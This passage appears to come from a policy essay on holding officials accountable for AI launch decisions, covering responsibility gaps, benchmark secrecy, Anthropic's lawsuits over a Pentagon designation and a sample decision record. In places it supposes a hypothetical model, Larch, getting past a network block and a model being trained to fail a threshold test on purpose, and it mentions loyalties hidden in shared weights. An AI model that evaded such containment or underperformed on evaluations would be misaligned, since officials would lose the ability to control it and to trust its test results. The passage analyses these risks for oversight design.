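The project could also be less centralised. The government might train the most expensive models in one secure place and license several companies to adapt and sell them, while the armed forces bought from more than one of these companies. More people would then decide how the models are used, but every company would start from the same weights. A loyalty hidden in those weights could carry over into all of their products, so the armed forces would need at least one supplier whose model did not come from the national laboratory.

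## Holding the deciders to account

A launch that officials approve may hurt people, and so may a decision to stop one. Accountability means that the officials then have to explain themselves to somebody who can do something about it. For a launch decision this requires four things:

1. a named person made the decision;
2. that person recorded the reasons before the decision took effect;
3. somebody outside the decider's chain of command is entitled to see the reasons and question them;
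4. a bad answer has a consequence, such as a reversed decision, compensation or a lost job.

Suppose one of the six organisations Ardley dropped from its partner list in April was a hospital, and in May attackers entered its network through a flaw that Larch would have found. The hospital asks who removed it from the list. Ardley replies that federal testers requested the removal, the testers reply that the decision was legally Ardley's, and both are right. The testers may have had a good reason, since they feared that Larch would find flaws faster than hospitals could repair them. But nobody has to defend that reason, and the hospital has no document that explains the decision.

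### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. People often respond by blaming whoever was at the top, who may have known nothing, or by blaming the whole organisation, which excuses each member. Thompson preferred to judge individuals by what they did, what they knew and what they could have done instead. People can still be responsible if they only advised the person who decided, or if a colleague would have done the same in their place.

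If Larch gets around a bank's network block in July, Thompson's approach leads to different verdicts on different people at Ardley. The two engineers warned their head of research in writing. She gave them ten days and then let 600 colleagues use the model. Someone may have shortened their memo to a line about a network issue. The chief executive launched without asking what the line meant. An investigator could determine who was responsible for what, but only with the memo, the summary and the dates.

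In 2014 Thompson put more weight on designing the process in advance. Particular people would be responsible for how an organisation makes decisions, and would answer for a bad process even if no disaster followed. At Ardley, for example, one manager could be responsible for delivering every written objection to the chief executive. She would have failed at her job if one went missing, whether or not Larch ever caused harm.

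The American arrangements of 2026 spread responsibility across several offices. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the Commerce Secretary called its chief executive, and a testing centre in his department examined the model. If the limited release was a mistake, each of them can blame another or point out that OpenAI agreed to it.

### Whether a learning machine leaves nobody responsible

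Some philosophers think AI creates a worse problem, in which nobody is responsible even once investigators know who did what. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict or control what it does. The makers of a learning system did not write the rules it ends up following, and its operators can't foresee its behaviour, so there is a "responsibility gap".

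Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose that such a weapon kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. It seems unfair to blame the programmer if he could not have foreseen the weapon's choices, or the commander if her orders did not determine its targets, and punishing the machine would achieve nothing. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

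The best reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even when they can't predict each result. An artillery officer does not know where every shell will land, but he is responsible for choosing to use artillery near a village. Suppose officials approve a drone for use in a desert after tests in which it mistook 2% of civilian trucks for military ones. If it makes mistakes at that rate in the desert, the officials are responsible for having accepted that risk. If a commander sends it into a city, outside the approved limits, she is responsible. If the rate in the desert turns out to be 10% because nobody tested the drone at dusk, the person who signed the test plan should have to explain the omission. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons takes the same approach, requiring the people who authorise, direct or operate them to use appropriate care and obey the laws of war.

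This reply works better for political and professional responsibility than for criminal responsibility. Military law can punish commanders for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them. A drone is not a subordinate who can commit a crime, so prosecutors would usually have to prove that a person was reckless or meant harm. After an unforeseen failure, they may find that nobody was reckless or meant harm.

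But human control has not guaranteed that someone is held responsible either. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew thought the aircraft was descending to attack, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing. People made every important decision, yet the Navy punished no one. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

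The opposite injustice, blaming an operator for a system she barely controlled, may be more common. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. An officer who has 36 seconds to check each target that Larch proposes could easily become one. Her superiors chose the pace, so their approval should record how much time the trials allowed for each target.

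### The dispute over secrecy

The NSA's benchmark for covered models is classified, and the White House has not published the framework for reviewing them. This makes it hard for outsiders to question decisions made under these rules.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to answer them, or to fail them so that it stays below the threshold. The questions might also reveal flaws in software that people still use, or show a foreign intelligence service which attacks the NSA considers difficult. These reasons apply only weakly to the framework, which reportedly covers which models qualify, when companies submit them and how officials handle them. A better defence of keeping the framework secret is that the scheme is voluntary, so nobody can be punished for breaking a rule they have not seen.

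More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework anyway. Stan reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which argues that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. Those developers know what documents to prepare, while a company with 40 employees might spend a month on the wrong ones or delay a model that officials never wanted to see.

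Members of Congress cannot tell whether officials are following the framework if they do not know what it requires. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point could matter a great deal to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has found vulnerabilities in American models before their release. If the framework restricted the institute's access to models, outsiders might notice only that the institute had stopped publishing reports.

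The Cato Institute thinks it is misleading to call the arrangement voluntary. It points out that Emil Michael, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not cooperate. Officials could then get what they want through "jawboning" (informal pressure backed by a threat) without publishing reasons or meeting any set criteria. A future president could use the same pressure on a company whose models he considered "too woke".

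A company can sue over a formal order even if officials don't publish their reasons, and the lawsuit can force the government to hand over the documents behind the order. Cato therefore goes too far in claiming that a company cannot go to court without published reasons. A company that merely agreed to a telephone request is in a much weaker position, because there is no order for a judge to cancel.

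Two other rules make it harder to challenge these decisions in court. The White House order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer whose 30-day review lasted 45 days could not sue for breach of the order. In 2018 Congress also exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge an agency's reasoning. Anthropic could have argued in June that the suspension of Fable 5 was unconstitutional, but it would have had trouble getting a court to consider whether it was reasonable.

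### What officials could publish

An examination board publishes its syllabus and keeps the questions secret. The government could do the same, and publish:

- the framework, including deadlines, exemptions and the official responsible for each step;
- a description of the threshold in words, such as the ability to take over a well-defended company network without human help;
- the grounds on which officials may ask for a delay or object to a customer;
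- the dates, result and conditions of each review, once the model is out;
- old test questions, after the software companies have repaired the flaws in them.

OpenAI already publishes a description of its "Critical" level for hacking ability without revealing its tests. Annual totals would also help, though with only half a dozen developers taking part, a careful reader might work out which company a figure refers to.

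Officials could also prove that they hadn't moved the threshold after seeing a model's score. Before testing Larch, the NSA would put its questions and threshold in a file, add random characters, and publish the file's digital fingerprint. The random characters would prevent anyone from working out the contents from the fingerprint. An inspector with a clearance could later check that the file matched the fingerprint.

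Outside experts could check the quality of the tests without any new law. The White House order directs officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A few university researchers with clearances could therefore examine whether the benchmark measures the ability to attack real networks or only skill at puzzles.

### Anthropic's two lawsuits

The courts have not ruled on any government decision to approve or suspend the release of an AI model. The closest case is Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon, which designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude. The case concerns buying a model rather than releasing one, but judges had to decide how far to trust officials who cite national security.

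The Pentagon used two statutes, so Anthropic sued twice on 9 March. It challenged the designation under section 3252 of Title 10 in a federal district court in California. Challenges under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The two courts reached opposite results on largely the same events.

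| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk under the statute | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| The procedures that officials skipped | Important enough to help defeat the designation | Harmless |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
| Result | Designation cancelled, 27 August | Designation upheld by two votes to one, 25 September |

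Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a four-page memo by Emil Michael as the government's entire rationale. The memo was dated Monday 2 March, three days after Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation. In it, Michael called Anthropic hostile, but on 4 March he emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal.

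The reasons also changed. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version, but the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

Section 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier without the usual hearing, but Congress added other safeguards in its place. He must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that nothing less drastic would work, and tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. Hegseth wrote that nothing less drastic was available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had looked. Hegseth's six identical letters to the committees discussed no alternatives. The Pentagon's own rules also required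 a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, although he was the official negotiating with Anthropic.

Lin ruled that the Pentagon had misused the statute, retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a chance to respond. She also struck down Hegseth's wider order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no statutory basis. But Anthropic failed to show that the president had no constitutional authority to tell agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon remains free to buy from another company.

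The judges in Washington were reluctant to interfere from the beginning. In April they refused to suspend the designation while they considered it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called the model a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

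Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September. The 2018 act covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that the act does not require malice. It was enough that Anthropic's training of Claude could limit what the military did with it, even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. Henderson dissented, reading the act to require malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

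The majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one government agency. Lin seems to have considered the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and gave it little weight. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem, and she saw no evidence that the agency was dissatisfied.

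The majority has a respectable argument from the wording of the 2018 act, because "any person" is plainly broader than "adversary". But this reading leads to odd results. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which criticizes the ruling, asks whether a cloud company would become a security risk by threatening to cut off a customer that didn't pay.

The ruling on procedure is harder to defend. The Pentagon had not given Anthropic the advance notice and chance to respond that the act normally requires. The majority accepted that the matter was urgent, since the war with Iran began within days of the dispute, and noted that Anthropic responded later without changing Hegseth's mind. But an official who has publicly announced a decision is unlikely to change it. If courts treat his refusal as proof that an earlier hearing would have been useless, officials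 can avoid the hearing by announcing their decisions first.

Seventeen former national-security officials from administrations of both parties made a similar complaint when they urged the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. They described the process as "conclusion first and justification later", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

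Both rulings stand for now. The section 3252 designation and the wider ban on contractors have no effect unless a higher court reinstates them. Under the 2018 act, the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic's products from its systems and contracts. According to Mondaq, contractors need to remove the products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since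 2018. That prediction relies on only three cases, and courts refuse most such requests.

### Courts, committees, inspectors, inquiries and damages

Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation 17 days after Anthropic sued. Her final ruling took 171 days, and the D.C. Circuit's took 200. A suspension like Fable 5's, which lasted 19 days, would end long before a court's final ruling on whether it was lawful.

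| | Speed | Access to secrets | Power to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Weeks for a temporary order, months for a ruling | Judges can read secret evidence in private | Can cancel the decision |
| Legislative committees | Weeks for a hearing, often years for a law | Good for defence and intelligence committees, poor for others | Can cut funds or change the law, but can't reverse a decision alone |
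| Inspectors general | Usually months | Nearly everything in their own agency | Can only recommend |
| Independent inquiries | Months to years | Depends on their terms | Can only recommend, but may change the next launch |
| Liability suits | Usually years | Poor, because the state can withhold secrets | Can compensate victims and deter carelessness |

A committee can ask questions quickly, but it will do so only if its members want the answers. Hegseth's letters to Congress left out the discussion that the statute required, and the committees did not ask him for it. Lawmakers from a president's own party are often reluctant to embarrass him.

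An inspector general investigates an agency from within and has a legal right to its records. The NSA's inspector general could find out whether the agency's director applied the same threshold to two rival companies. But the president can dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons that the law requires. A judge later ruled the removals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

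Independent inquiries are best at finding out why a decision went wrong, but some take much longer than others. The Challenger commission reported in four months. Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war took seven years, partly because it had to negotiate with the government over which secret documents it could publish. If an inquiry into an AI launch took seven years, the model would be out of use by the time the report came out, though the findings about the officials might still be useful.

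Liability can give victims money, which other ways of holding officials to account rarely do. Americans can sue their government for negligence but generally not over a policy choice, so they usually couldn't sue if an official weighed the evidence and approved a bad model. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of an infant who caught polio from an oral vaccine claimed that officials had licensed it without first receiving test data that the rules required. The Supreme Court allowed the suit because officials have no discretion to skip a mandatory step. A victim may therefore be able to sue if officials approve a launch without the results of a particular test required by statute, but would have little basis for a suit if the rule only called for testing "as appropriate".

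Two weeks later, in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, the same court protected military suppliers. The family of a Marine who drowned in a helicopter could not hold the helicopter's maker liable for the design of the escape hatch if three conditions were met: the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the helicopter conformed to them, and the maker had warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. An AI developer might use this defence after a military failure. The condition about warnings would then give the developer a reason to tell the government about its engineers' objections, because it could lose the defence if it concealed one.

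Secrecy can defeat a lawsuit. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians aboard, on the grounds that it might reveal secret equipment. One victim's daughter found the declassified report in 2000. It contained a good deal about poor maintenance and little about the equipment. A judge should at least read such a document privately before letting the government withhold it.

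These remedies work best together. A developer whose model is offline needs a hearing before a judge or an appeals board within days. An inspector general can examine the secret evidence over the following months. An inquiry makes sense after a serious accident, and victims should be able to claim compensation however long the other remedies take.

### Two kinds of mistake

People harmed by a launch can usually find out that something happened to them, but when officials block a useful model, a hospital may never learn that the model would have prevented an attack. Officials therefore expect more blame for approving something harmful than for stopping something useful. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the Food and Drug Administration in the mid-1970s, complained that he could not find a single congressional investigation into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were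 too frequent to count. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to new medicines. The protest drew attention to the people harmed by delay, and the agency soon sped up its reviews of drugs for life-threatening illnesses.

AI officials may feel the opposite pressure, from a White House that wants to stay ahead of China and from companies that can contact the White House directly. So a reviewing body should count both the dangerous models it approves and the safe ones it blocks. Suppose it examines 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous, with tests that catch 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. It blocks 8 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and lets 2 dangerous models through. The body will tighten its tests and block more safe models if critics look only at the 2 it let through, or loosen the tests if they look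 only at the 19 safe ones it blocked.

Wrongful refusals are hard to count because nobody can observe what a blocked model would have done. Six months after a refusal, an inspector could check whether another developer had released a model with the same abilities and, if so, whether it had caused harm. If it had caused none, the refusal may have been a mistake, or the other developer may have had better safeguards.

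Even the cost to the blocked company can be hard to establish. Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, while its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Hegseth announced the designation. Yet Anthropic gave the California court unrebutted evidence that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, mostly because other customers might leave. Neither the contract's value nor the estimate of lost revenue includes what those customers would lose.

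### A model decision record

Without a written record, a court or an inspector has to rely on memories and on explanations written later, though a record can't force anyone to decide well. The former officials who supported Anthropic want agencies to identify a specific threat, assess the consequences, consider alternatives and write down their reasons before they act. Section 3252 already requires much of this, but Hegseth's designation shows how an official can satisfy it with a stock phrase. The record should therefore be specific. For example, officials should name the less intrusive measures they rejected and explain why, instead of writing only that "less intrusive measures are not available."

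The decider should sign the record before the decision takes effect. In an emergency, a half-page record could be enough for the first day, but the full version should follow within a week, and each part should be dated. Officials should use the same form for approvals, refusals and suspensions, so that they can't avoid explaining themselves by choosing one over another.

Suppose that Congress had made one official the launch authority for covered models before Ardley sought to release Larch to its partners. Her record might look like this:

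| Item | Entry for Larch |
|---|---|
| Decision | Ardley may give Larch to 34 of its 40 proposed partners from 1 May; six refused for now |
| Decider and legal power | Helen Marsh, launch authority, under the section of the act on covered models; signed 24 April, 4 p.m. |
| System | Larch, version 1.0, with the fingerprint of its weights; no internet access from inside a partner's network |
| Evidence | Three weeks of federal tests and Ardley's own results, with the number of runs and failures for each; no tests on networks with active defenders |
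| Specific risk | Larch finds flaws in hospital software faster than the six can repair them, so a thief or a dishonest employee could use them first |
| Expected benefit | The 34 partners can repair their own systems before the public release in June |
| Alternatives | Delay for everyone: rejected because it would leave 34 networks weaker. Supervised access for the six: rejected because Ardley has too few staff until June |
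| Objections | Memo from two Ardley engineers about the internet block, attached unedited; Marsh requires a second barrier that doesn't depend on Larch's behaviour |
| Contacts and interests | Every call from Ardley, its rivals or the White House about the decision; Marsh and her advisers own no shares in AI companies |
| Limits and expiry | Approval lapses on 31 July, or at once if an update exceeds the tested capabilities or Larch gets past the second barrier |
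| Right to question | Ardley and the six can appeal to an independent board, which must answer within five days; the inspector general and two committees of Congress get the full record |
| Secrecy | Public summary on the day of release; test questions and the names of flawed products withheld until the repairs are done, with the name of the official who withheld them |
| Review of the decision | On 24 October an inspector checks for attacks that used Larch and for attacks on the six that Larch could have prevented |
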